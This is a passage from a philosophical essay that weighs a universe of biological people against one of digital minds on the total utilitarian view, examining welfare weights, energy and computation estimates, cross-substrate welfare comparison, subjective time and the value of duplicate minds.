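Williams objected in particular to the Ideal Observer, an imaginary figure who takes on everyone's suffering equally and whom some utilitarians use as a guide to impartial judgement. He argued that if we felt all that suffering for a moment and acted on it, we would annihilate the planet. This is a serious objection to an observer who notices only suffering, but a total utilitarian's observer would also notice happiness, and everyone in both of our universes is happy.

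Williams also imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who conclude that things will never go better in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He thought opponents of the human prejudice might have to agree, and that the only remaining question would then be "Which side are you on?"

In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen put a version of this case to Singer, a utilitarian philosopher. Cowen supposed that aliens might do away with us and be happier on Earth than we are, and said he knew no utilitarian who would fight on their side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. He first assumed that the aliens were wise, gave human interests their full weight and had correctly concluded that a better world required us to go. Cowen then asked about aliens who were happier than us but not wise.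 Singer still sided with them, because their interests would then coincide with the general good. When Cowen accused him of betraying his fellow humans, Singer said he didn't put loyalty to his species above the good of everyone affected. He also said he wouldn't know what to do if there were no common measure of human and alien happiness.

Singer's answer goes well beyond ranking two possible universes, since the aliens would get rid of billions of living people. Someone could agree that the aliens' Earth would contain more happiness and still fight for the humans.

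Suppose you can rescue either your mother or two strangers from a fire. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu note in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* that on some views you would be morally required to save your mother. You could save her without believing that two deaths are better than one. If the strangers are a couple, their daughter would be equally justified in rescuing them, and you and she could still agree on which outcome is worse. Bostrom and Yudkowsky similarly allow that parents have special duties to their own child that they wouldn't have to another child exactly like it, although both children have the same moral status.

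Likewise, a human or a digital person who controlled the resources of a galaxy might be permitted to settle it with their own kind. If loyalty also determined which universe was better, the ranking would depend on who was choosing. The total view rules that out, because it ranks populations by a sum that is the same for everybody. So someone who uses the total view only to rank outcomes can consistently say that the digital universe is far better and that humans may choose the biological one. A utilitarian like Singer can't consistently say both, because utilitarians think we ought to bring about the best outcome.

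Even this permission needs a defence, since people have also claimed a right to favour their own race. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu look for one in the work of Thomas Hurka, who argues that partiality is reasonable among people who share a history that has produced something good. On his view, a former SS soldier can't appeal to comradeship with other SS soldiers, because what they did together was evil. Savulescu had earlier criticised Williams's argument, and Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) answers that criticism.

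Hurka's test gives us a reason to favour people alive today, but much less reason to favour humans who might live around a distant star in a million years. Digital people who had grown up among us would share more of our history than those distant humans would. Someone might still value humanity's survival in itself, but they would then be rejecting the second claim instead of the first.

### The weight that would restore parity

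Loyalty does not change the ranking, so a defender of the biological universe who wants to keep the total view has to return to weights. Suppose each unit of biological welfare counts k times as much as a unit of digital welfare. The ratio of the biological total to the digital total is then k × d/b, which equals 1 when k = b/d. The two universes are therefore equally good when the weight equals the efficiency gap, which is 1,000 in the running example.

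In the earlier rescue case, each person would gain 50 units of welfare. If we had to choose between saving one biological person and 999 digital people, a weight of 1,000 would make the biological person's gain count as 50,000 units. The digital people's gains would add up to 49,950, so we would have to let all 999 die. Smaller weights have less drastic implications, but they also add less to the value of the biological universe.

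| Weight on biological welfare | Biological total ÷ digital total | Most digital people one biological person outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 999 |

Neither Kagan nor Williams defends a weight close to the one in the bottom row. The two ends of Kagan's illustrative scale differ by a factor of ten, and he would apply the scale to differences between minds. A philosopher might well say that a person's pain matters a thousand times as much as an insect's, but that claim would rely on a psychological gap that doesn't exist between equally capable people. A weight of ten would already severely discount the lives of equally capable people, and it raises the ratio only to a hundredth.

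The parity weight also depends, oddly, on how efficient computers are. If a better chip halved the energy that a digital person needs, the efficiency gap would double and the parity weight would rise to 2,000. A biological person's toothache would then have to matter twice as much as before, relative to a digital person's. Parfit wanted reasons that don't depend on the paradox, and it is hard to see how such a reason could support a weight that changes with the efficiency of computers.

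A defender could avoid this by giving biological welfare absolute priority, so that any amount of it outweighs any amount of digital welfare. No improvement in chips would then affect the ranking. But this view would require us to cure one human's mild headache rather than end the agony of ten trillion digital people.

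## How many more digital beings the same resources could support

The best-known figures that could replace the running example's efficiency gap of 1,000 come from *Astronomical Waste*, and they suggest a gap a trillion times as large. Bostrom imagined a star powering a planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology, which could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. He put the human brain's processing rate at roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and thought that simulating enough of a mind's surroundings to give it ordinary human experiences would take little more. One star could therefore run

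10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ digital minds.

He supposed that about 10¹⁰ biological people could live around an average star, slightly more than now live on Earth. The efficiency gap would then be 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁵, or a million billion.

Bostrom's calculations give a loss of about 3.2 × 10²⁸ digital lives or 3.2 × 10¹³ biological lives for each second of delay, a ratio of 10¹⁵. Both assume 10¹³ stars and lives that last a century. He rounded the first number up to 10²⁹ and the second down to 10¹³, so the figures he gives seem to imply a ratio of 10¹⁶.

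He meant the biological figure only as a cautious minimum. An underestimate would not weaken his argument about delay, but it would make the efficiency gap look larger than it is.

### Where the gap of 10¹⁵ comes from

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If 10²⁵ digital minds share this power equally, each gets 38 watts, nearly twice the roughly 20 watts that a human brain uses. If 10¹⁰ biological people share it equally, each gets 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is nearly 2,000 times the power all of humanity used in 2024, which Sharma (2026) puts at about 2 × 10¹³ watts in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

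Ten billion people on a planet like Earth live on the light that reaches the planet, about one part in two billion of the star's output. The gap of 10¹⁵ therefore compares digital settlers who capture all the starlight with biological settlers who use almost none of it, but the two universes in the puzzle are supposed to use the same resources.

Biological settlers could capture the star's light too, if they lived in artificial habitats in space. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, sees strong reasons to prefer such habitats to the surfaces of planets, because building outside a planet's gravity takes less energy and there is no weather. If the habitats use the star's whole output and each person needs 10 kilowatts, the star can support 3.8 × 10²² people, and the efficiency gap falls to a factor of about 260. If a digital mind needs only 10¹⁵ operations per second,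 a hundredth of Bostrom's figure, the gap is about 26,000.

| Assumptions | Digital minds per star | Biological people per star | Power per digital mind | Power per biological person | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's figures | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 38 W | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ W | 10¹⁵ |
| Habitats, 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind | 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²² | 38 W | 10,000 W | 260 |
| Habitats, 10¹⁵ operations per second per mind | 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²² | 0.38 W | 10,000 W | 26,000 |

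Unused starlight accounts for a factor of nearly four trillion in the original gap, and the remaining factor of 260 comes from supporting each mind with fewer resources.

The 10 kilowatts per person is an assumption, and the gap is proportional to it. On Sharma's figures, the average person today uses about 2.5 kilowatts, not counting the sunlight that grows their food. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts of food energy, so if crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food, feeding one person takes 10 kilowatts of light. Heating and construction would add to that. People might need much less if they learned to make food efficiently from electricity. If a person needed only the 100 watts of food energy, the gap would shrink from 260-fold to 2.6-fold.

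Newberry's own estimates contain a milder version of the same mismatch. He multiplies Earth's capacity by two billion and gets about 2 × 10¹⁹ biological people in the Solar System. For digital people, he sets aside 1% of the Sun's output, at 20 watts each, and gets about 10²³. The digital population is about 5,000 times larger, but the biological one uses a hundred times as much sunlight. Each biological person takes about 19 million watts and each digital person takes 20, so equal resources would support nearly a million times as many digital people. Newberry also objects that Bostrom's later estimate, from 2014, allows far too few biological people per star. That estimate gives 10³⁵ biological lives and 10⁵⁸ digital ones, though Bostrom didn't mean the two numbers as a ratio.

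On the total view, a 260-fold gap still leaves the biological universe with less than half a percent of the value of the digital one. But to make the two universes equal, biological welfare would have to count only 260 times as much as digital welfare, instead of a million billion times as much. With this smaller gap, moderate doubts about whether digital minds are conscious could also substantially affect the comparison.

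### How much computation a mind needs

The hundredfold difference between 260 and 26,000 exists because researchers disagree about how many operations a brain performs per second. A brain doesn't do arithmetic the way a chip does, so they have to decide which events to count as operations. Sharma gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The low end counts only the electrical spikes that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. Higher estimates also count the processing in the branches that receive those signals, and slower chemical effects.

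For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) used four estimation methods and consulted more than 30 experts. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the work, he writes that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. But a computer might do everything a person can do while feeling less, or nothing, so a digital person with an equally good life could need more than 10¹⁵ operations per second.

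Copying a brain in detail could take vastly more computation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. The report works through two fairly simple kinds of model. In one, each neuron is a single point that fires when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five compartments with their own electrical currents. Neither includes the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so a digital person built this way couldn't form new long-term memories. Few people would call that life as good as an ordinary human one, so the comparison must also include the computation needed for memory.

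If a mind needed 10³⁰ operations per second, Bostrom's star could run only 10¹² such minds, while the same light could support 3.8 × 10²² biological people in habitats. Digital and biological people would need equal energy if a mind required about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a few hundred times Bostrom's figure. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on what individual molecules in the brain are doing should therefore doubt that digital people would need less energy than biological ones. A computer would have to calculate the molecular behaviour that happens naturally in a brain.

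### Computers and brains today

A brain-scale computation now uses much more energy than a brain. Sharma estimates that 2026 hardware performs about 10¹² operations per joule in sustained use, after allowing for cooling, memory and idle time. At that rate, 10¹⁵ operations per second take 1 kilowatt and 10¹⁷ take 100 kilowatts, which is 50 to 5,000 times the power of a brain. The most favorable figures for computers are manufacturers' peak speeds for very low-precision arithmetic. One leading 2026 chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which would reduce the 1 kilowatt estimate to 40 watts, still twice what a brain uses.

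Real simulations need more resources than these calculations suggest. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a human-scale brain model that ran on 14,000 graphics processors. Such processors typically draw hundreds of watts each, so the model would have needed megawatts. This is partly because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Every two years over the past 30 years, the peak speed of processors has roughly tripled, while the speed of memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

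For the two universes, however, we need to compare a digital mind with a whole person, because a brain can't live without a body, and the body needs food and housing. The table uses the same 10 kilowatts per person as before.

| Operations per second per mind | Power on 2026 hardware | Gap on 2026 hardware | Gap with Bostrom's star-powered computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 kW | 10 | 26,000 |
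| 10¹⁶ | 10 kW | 1 | 2,600 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 kW | 0.1 | 260 |
| 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 26,000 kW | 0.0004 | 1 |

With today's chips, a digital person might use anywhere from a tenth to ten times as much energy as a biological one. The claim that digital people need far less energy is a forecast about future hardware.

The forecast is reasonable. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient ordinary chips can become before they reach physical limits. Chips lose energy mainly by switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The researchers took plausible minimum values for each quantity involved, such as wire length and voltage, and combined them at random many times. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, give or take about a factor of five.

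Bostrom's star-powered computer performs 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, so it is no more efficient than ordinary chips may one day become. But that comparison uses the ceiling for four-bit operations, which work with numbers that can take only 16 values. For the 16-bit operations common in machine learning, Ho and colleagues expect a ceiling of about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, roughly 200 times better than a leading chip of 2023. If minds need 16-bit precision, the gap of 260 falls to 29 and the gap of 26,000 falls to 2,900.

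### Landauer's limit

Physics also sets a minimum cost for computation of a certain kind. Landauer's principle, as Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) puts it, is that erasing one bit of information takes at least

kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 becomes 0 whatever it was before, and the disorder it loses has to go somewhere, so it ends up as heat in the surroundings. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

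That is more than 100,000 times the operations per joule of Bostrom's computer. The real gap is smaller, because one arithmetic operation usually involves many bits. Sharma also warns against treating the comparison as exact. But the limit still leaves room for computers far more efficient than today's.

A 20-watt brain at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The further the brain operates below this limit, the more room there is for computers that do far more with the same power. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) estimates how close the brain comes to the limit by counting two different things, and the results differ greatly.

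One estimate assumes that every synapse needs its own detailed simulation of electrical currents, at 1.2 million operations per second. With about 8,000 synapses on each of 100 billion neurons, the brain would perform nearly 10²¹ operations per second. Sandberg concludes that the brain uses about 17 times the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. His value for the limit is too low, and the usual formula gives a ratio of about 7. If each operation erased several bits, the brain would be at the limit.

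The other count uses a mathematical model of a network of neurons that loses about one bit of information each time a neuron fires. If each of 100 billion neurons fires once a second, the brain loses 10¹¹ bits per second. Erasing that much information at Landauer's limit would take less than a billionth of a watt. By this count, the brain uses about 100 billion times more energy than it has to.

If the detailed count is right, a digital mind that has to do the same work at the same temperature would need at least about 3 watts. A person needs 10 kilowatts, so the efficiency gap could not exceed a factor of about 3,500. Almost all of the digital person's advantage would come from having no body to feed and house. If the other count is right, Landauer's limit hardly constrains the gap.

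The detailed count probably overstates how much computation a digital mind needs. Sandberg mentions a simpler model of a neuron that reproduces the firing pattern with about a hundredth of the operations. He also doubts that artificial minds need to imitate neurons. A person takes an hour to add a thousand numbers that a computer adds in microseconds, because the human brain adds them in a roundabout way. Similar shortcuts may exist for other kinds of thinking, although a mind that used them might also feel less.

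One way around Landauer's limit is to use reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits. Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate because building them would require a substantial redesign of ordinary chips. The other way is to run computers cold, since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion to temperature. A computer at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300. But a surface at 30 kelvin sheds heat 10,000 times more slowly, so a computer that used a star's whole output would need a radiator 10,000 times as large. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999), the manuscript from which Bostrom took his 10⁴² operations per second, lists waste heat among the main obstacles to building such a machine.

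### Matter, hardware and travel

Material may be scarcer than energy. In *Matrioshka Brain*, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) calculated that a computer made of nested shells around a star would be 9 × 10¹⁸ times as powerful as the best supercomputer of the day, but would take more material than is currently available.

The same problem is worse for biological people. If the 3.8 × 10²² people that sunlight could support divided Earth's mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms equally, each would get about 160 kilograms. Much of that would go into the person's own body, and the rest would have to provide air, water, soil, walls and shielding against radiation. The other planets contain more matter, but most of it is hydrogen and helium. If each person needed 10 tonnes of solid material, Earth's mass would be enough for only 6 × 10²⁰ people, about a sixtieth as many as sunlight could support.

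Digital people would run short of matter as well. An equal share of Earth's mass would be 600 grams each for 10²⁵ minds and 6 grams each for 10²⁷. Nobody knows whether a machine that small could run a person. If matter runs out before energy for both kinds, the efficiency gap is the mass a biological person needs divided by the mass a digital person needs. If those masses were 10 tonnes and 600 grams, the gap would be about 17,000, so counting matter could easily raise the gap above 260.

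Digital beings also need hardware. Ho and colleagues report that an H100, the leading chip of 2023, sold for about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over a working life of five years, so comparing only electricity bills would have left out about nine tenths of the cost. One such chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best. On the low estimate, a digital person would therefore have cost at least $6,600 a year at 2023 prices, which is more than many humans live on. Hardware matters less in the long run, because chips get cheaper and a civilisation that recycles its old machines has to mine the material only once.

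Shortages of this kind may not limit the number of digital minds soon. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* forecasts that there will be enough computing power for most purposes up to 2050, and that the number of digital minds will therefore depend more on demand. The efficiency gap becomes important when a civilisation tries to fill all the space it has.

Biological people also need things that digital people can replace with software. Shulman and Bostrom point out that housing and transport usually cost more than virtual goods that meet the same needs, and that digital minds need not suffer from bad weather, pollution or disease. But a digital person would still need some kind of surroundings. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, people who argue that a copied brain needs a body often point to the harm that losing sensation or movement does to real brains. On the most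 demanding view, a faithful copy would need a simulation of the original body, including its hormones. Others think a generic virtual body would be enough, because people who lose limbs or receive artificial organs keep their memories and character. Bostrom's estimate assumes that simulating the body and surroundings takes little computation compared with running the brain.

Running a digital mind faster doesn't much reduce the resources needed for a given amount of experience. The mind has more experience in a year, but it also needs more hardware, roughly in proportion at moderate speeds.

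Travel between stars seems much easier for digital people, but this adds little to their overall advantage because each star has to be reached only once. A ship could carry them as stored data, switched off for the journey, whereas living passengers would need food and air for centuries. Newberry compares the difference to that between missions with and without a crew. But if 1,000 people arrived and their numbers doubled every 30 years, they would reach 3.8 × 10²² after about 65 doublings, or some 2,000 years, and the Sun will shine for another five billion years. Even a voyage that used enormous resources would add almost nothing per being when divided among so many descendants. A difference in speed would matter more, because the expansion of space puts the most distant galaxies out of reach of slower ships.

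### Minds that are neither digital nor human

Vinding argues in *Does digital or "traditional" sentience dominate in expectation?* that future minds could be artificial without being digital, which would be an alternative to both digital people and people in habitats. Such minds might run on computers made of living neurons, or on engineered descendants of the small clumps of brain tissue that biologists already grow in laboratories.

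A biological mind might need very little power if its brain were kept alive in a tank and connected to a virtual world as pleasant as any that digital people enjoy. A human brain uses 20 watts, about half of what each digital mind gets in Bostrom's estimate. If electricity could be turned into nutrients with 10% efficiency, the brain would need 200 watts, plus whatever the tank and virtual world require. Not counting those extras, it would use about five times as much power as a 38-watt digital mind. With perfectly efficient conversion, it would use less power than the digital mind.

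A brain in a tank is a biological being, since it runs on living tissue. So most of the 260-fold gap comes from the energy used for bodies, farms and houses, and a civilisation could avoid much of that use without giving up neurons. Many people who are attached to the biological universe would be dismayed by one full of brains in tanks. They may care less about keeping the living brain than the human way of life around it, which uses nearly all the energy.

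## What being equally well off requires, and how digital beings are counted

We can't infer anything about value from the number of beings a star can support until we know how well their lives go. In the running example, every life has 100 units of welfare. A biological person and a digital person can both have 100 units only if their welfare falls on the same scale, with the same unit and the same zero.

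The zero point of wellbeing is hard to find even for humans. *Mind and Value*, a philosophical research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, discusses a survey scale whose midpoint is supposed to be neutral. Most people place themselves below the midpoint, but it probably lies well above the level at which people stop thinking a life is worth living. The location of the zero point matters a great deal on the total view, because it determines whether a life adds value or subtracts it.

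### Comparing welfare across substrates

In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) let each individual's welfare range cover only part of a scale from −1 to 1, because an elephant may be able to feel much better and much worse than an ant can. On the simpler scale they start from, every individual's range runs from −1 to 1, so an ant and an elephant that are each halfway to their best state are equally well off. Suppose instead that the elephant's range is −0.9 to 0.9 and the ant's is −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it could be then has a welfare of −0.09, and an ant that is 50% as badly off as it could be has a welfare of −0.0045. The elephant's welfare is 20 times as far below zero, although the ant is closer to its own worst state.

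The puzzle requires digital and biological beings to be equally well off on the same scale. If a digital person's range of wellbeing is ten times as wide as a human's, the two are not equally well off when both are as happy as they can be.

Nobody can observe another being's range directly, so researchers look for outward signs of it, such as how much information a nervous system can process. Fischer and Sebo explain what would justify relying on such a sign, though they don't defend this particular one. Animals share an evolutionary history, and their feelings probably have similar structures and functions, so the same sign may mean roughly the same thing in a dog and a cat. A digital mind might have nothing like this in common with us, so it could process far more information than a human brain and still feel less.

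Fischer and Sebo nevertheless give four reasons for cautious optimism. Experts have doubted that we can compare welfare between humans, or between species, but researchers then found methods good enough for some purposes. Many decisions need only a rough comparison: someone who can save either an elephant or an ant from a burning house doesn't need to know exactly how much each would suffer. Digital beings, unlike ants, might be able to describe their experiences. And if welfare depends on desires or objective goods instead of feelings, we may be able to observe some of what determines it.

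The track record of earlier methods is weak evidence here, because those methods relied on a shared biology. Testimony is also doubtful, because engineers can train a system to describe feelings whether or not it has any, and Fischer and Sebo think scepticism about it is reasonable for now. Their point about rough comparisons is the most useful for the puzzle, because a thousandfold efficiency gap leaves a lot of room for error. Even if we have underestimated biological welfare tenfold, the two universes are still far from equal.

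The easiest case is an uploaded woman whose program does everything her brain did. If she is conscious, there is little reason to think the range of welfare she can experience has changed. That range is much harder to estimate for a mind that programmers designed from scratch. Caviola and Saad asked respondents how soon after the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* objects that an answer requires some idea of how these hypothetical minds work and how large an individual is. Welfare capacity also differs from actual welfare, since a being capable of great happiness can be miserable.

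Fischer and Sebo also consider a more pessimistic possibility, that human and digital experiences might be so different in kind that there is no fact about which is more intense. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that we can judge a life only by the standards of its own form of life, which would rule out comparing even an elephant with an ant. If either view is right, the puzzle disappears, because nobody can say that a digital and a biological person are equally happy or that the biological universe has a thousandth of the digital one's value.

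### Fast minds and slow minds

Digital people could think much faster than humans. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of an uploaded mind that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. Such a mind would live through 1,000 years of thoughts and feelings in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to run at least thousands of times faster than ours, given enough hardware, and argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much welfare a longer life brings.

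Suppose a biological person lives for 100 years and gains one unit of welfare a year. A digital person runs 1,000 times faster and is just as happy at every moment. The total welfare in the digital person's life depends on how long the program runs and on whether we count calendar years or years as the digital person experiences them.

| Person | Calendar time | Subjective time | Welfare if subjective years count | Welfare if calendar years count |
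|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100 years | 100 years | 100 | 100 |
| Digital | 36.5 days | 100 years | 100 | 0.1 |
| Digital | 1 year | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1 |
| Digital | 100 years | 100,000 years | 100,000 | 100 |

The two people are equally happy from moment to moment in every row. Their lifetime welfare is equal if the program runs for 36.5 days and subjective years count, or if it runs for a century and calendar years count.

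Most people who discuss the question favour subjective years. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time*, a summary of research on animals, argues that a faster rate of experience means more moments of pain from an injury that lasts a given time. It estimates a 70% chance that species' rates of experience differ in ways that matter morally.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen disagrees. He separates how long a pain feels from how long the sufferer believes it lasted. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it has to be part of the experience itself. Mogensen considers two theories of what subjective duration could be.

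On one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts run fast compared with the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped felt like five minutes. Mogensen argues that racing thoughts don't in themselves make a pain worse, though they might affect its intensity.

The other theory holds that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that time feels longer when there are more frames per second. Mogensen objects that a mind could have continuous experience, with no frames. He allows that extra frames would make a pain worse if there were moments of unconsciousness between them, because the pain would then fill more of each second. But that is a reason to care about clock time, and it limits how much worse the pain can get. If each frame lasted 10 milliseconds and each gap 90, closing every gap would make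 the pain ten times as bad, and running the mind a million times faster couldn't make it any worse than that.

The best-known argument for subjective time is a thought experiment in which tiny probes record everything that happens in the brain of a woman called Simone. After her death, people run simulations of her life at different speeds. One takes decades and another takes less than an hour. Simone's copies have the same experiences in the same order and can't tell which run they are in, so many people conclude that their lives contain the same amount of happiness. *Which Computations Do I Care About?* generalizes this into the rule that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you can't tell from the inside which one you are.

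Mogensen asks what it means for two experiences of different lengths to be indistinguishable. We have to decide which moment of one matches which moment of the other. If we match them by clock time, one copy may be at school while the faster one is at her wedding. Matching them by subjective time assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If we allow any matching, then for minds with almost no memory, a constant pain lasting two seconds is indistinguishable from the same pain lasting one, because each moment of the longer pain is identical to a moment of the shorter one. Yet the longer pain is surely worse.

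He also rejects the argument that the copies must have equal welfare because they perform the same computation. The standard mathematical model of computation leaves out how long each step takes, but real experiences take time, so the model may leave out something important.

Mogensen's replies show that the case for subjective time is weaker than it looks, but the alternative, counting calendar time, is hard to accept. It implies that an hour-long replay of Simone's 80-year life would contain about a 700,000th of the happiness she felt, although her copy would remember eight happy decades. It would also give a civilisation a strange reason to slow its people down. Power use is roughly proportional to speed, so a digital person slowed from human speed to a thousandth of it would need about a thousandth of the power. If slow minds have continuous experiences, the efficiency gap in the running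 example would rise from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of a million, although each digital person would have only 36.5 days' worth of thoughts in a century of happiness.

If the digital people run at human speed and live as long as the biological people, their lives are equal by both measures, so we don't need to settle this for the puzzle.

### A million copies of one person

Software is easy to copy, so a civilisation might fill its computers with a million copies of one happy woman, all living the same happy life. In the running example, each digital person counts separately. But if the copies are exactly alike, a million of them may not be worth a million times as much as one.

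In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

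Bostrom's argument is stronger if the universe is infinite, which he thinks quite likely, because chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nothing we do could then add pain or pleasure to the world. Bostrom thinks we should reject a view that makes it pointless to relieve suffering. The only opponent he found in print was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined surgeons swapping the parts of two identical brains, piece by piece, until each had taken the other's place. Zuboff concluded that a single subject had been present in both brains all along. Bostrom replies that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

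The welfare a computer produces per joule may depend on physical details such as the thickness of its wires. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious program. An engineer slides a thin insulating sheet lengthwise through all its wires and components, so that each half now runs the program independently. Bostrom concludes that one stream of experience has become two, and that a leaky sheet could produce a fractional number in between. For a hedonist who accepts this, the engineer has doubled the happiness without using more power.

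Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, grants that every copy of a person may have its own experiences and asks whether every copy's experiences add value. In the paper's thought experiment, Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and dying, but doctors can scan their brains. We can then use computers to run either N copies of Alice's future life or one life for each of N different people. Every life would be equally good, no copy would know about the others, and nothing inside the computers would affect anyone outside.

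If each life has value V, N copies of Alice and N different people are both worth N × V. Scanning one brain takes less work than scanning N, so someone who simply adds up the values should choose the N copies of Alice. Kent describes two views that reject this conclusion. On the milder view, which he calls replication inferiority, N copies of Alice are worth less than N different people. On the stronger view, replication futility, N copies of Alice are worth no more than one Alice.

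Kent finds it hard not to think that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. He would be grateful for the promise of an extra year of life as a simulation, but less grateful if told that other computers would replay the same year. It also seems unfair to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. But this complaint about fairness supports only the milder view, and it depends on the additional lives benefiting Alice.

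These intuitions are about happy lives, whereas Bostrom's central example is about pain. If a million happy copies of Alice are worth no more than one, consistency suggests that a million copies in agony are no worse than one, which few people will believe. Bostrom's point about an infinite universe also applies to replication futility. If every possible life already exists somewhere, creating anybody adds nothing, and both universes in the puzzle are worthless. Someone could avoid this by ignoring copies in distant galaxies, but they would have to explain why only a nearby copy makes Alice's life redundant.

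How we should count digital copies may depend on what welfare is. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), two copies with the same commitments have the same interests if welfare depends on desires or agency. Deleting one then need not frustrate any interest if the other continues their shared projects. The paper accepts that we may have to count each copy separately if welfare depends on experience. A hedonist therefore has more reason than a desire theorist to count a million copies as a million beings.

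If exact duplicates add nothing, the efficiency gap in the running example shrinks in proportion to the number of copies of each life.

| Copies of each digital life | Distinct digital lives | Digital total | Digital total ÷ biological total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 0.001 |

A civilisation with a million copies of everybody would have done better to support biological people, but it could instead have run ten trillion different digital people. Even if creating each new mind took as much energy as running it for a lifetime, digital people would still have a 500-fold advantage. Replication futility is therefore an objection to filling the universe with copies, but not to most of the case for a digital universe.

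Changing a few details in each copy wouldn't solve the problem. Kent points out that a brief glitch in the shade of one pixel of Alice's vision can't turn a worthless duplicate into a valuable life, so anyone who discounts exact copies must discount near-copies too. They then need a measure of how different two lives are, which people might misuse to claim that members of a group they dislike are all alike and so matter less. Kent suggests treating any two humans alive today as completely distinct. In a large enough population, though, some biological people may also live nearly the same life. If only ten billion significantly different lives were possible, ten billion biological people could live them all, and additional digital people would add no value.

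### When digital people can be better off

So far we have assumed that each digital person has exactly as much welfare as each biological person. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have much more, and list nine ways they could get more welfare from the same resources. Copying minds, their low cost of living and running them faster mostly provide more life. The other ways depend on how designers build the minds.

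Two of these concern pleasure. Human pleasure evolved to be limited by hunger, boredom and habituation, and designers could leave those limits out. They might also create pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal can add nearly as many, so natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Designers could make the best pleasures as strong as the worst pains.

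If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, digital minds could be made well off by giving them preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would refuse to count such a preference because it is unreasonable. Making preferences superhumanly strong is more difficult, because we can infer from a being's choices only how strong its preferences are relative to one another. If everything mattered to it a million times as much, it would make the same choices. We could give each being's preferences the same total weight, but a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person.

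Objective list theories also allow for superhuman lives. A digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and never do anything wrong, or maintain more friendships, and deeper ones, than a human has time for.

If these improvements gave each digital person 1,000 units of welfare with the same resources, the ratio in the running example would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. Biological people could also be improved, but Shulman and Bostrom expect this to be harder because it may require brain surgery or careful use of drugs, and because radical changes could destroy a person's identity. These are good reasons for caution with people who already exist, but they are much weaker for a civilisation that is settling empty galaxies and could design its biological people from the start.

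The last item on their list is the size of the mind. Suppose that a mind costing c has welfare proportional to cᵃ. A stock R supports R/c such minds, so total welfare is proportional to

(R/c) × cᵃ = R × cᵃ⁻¹.

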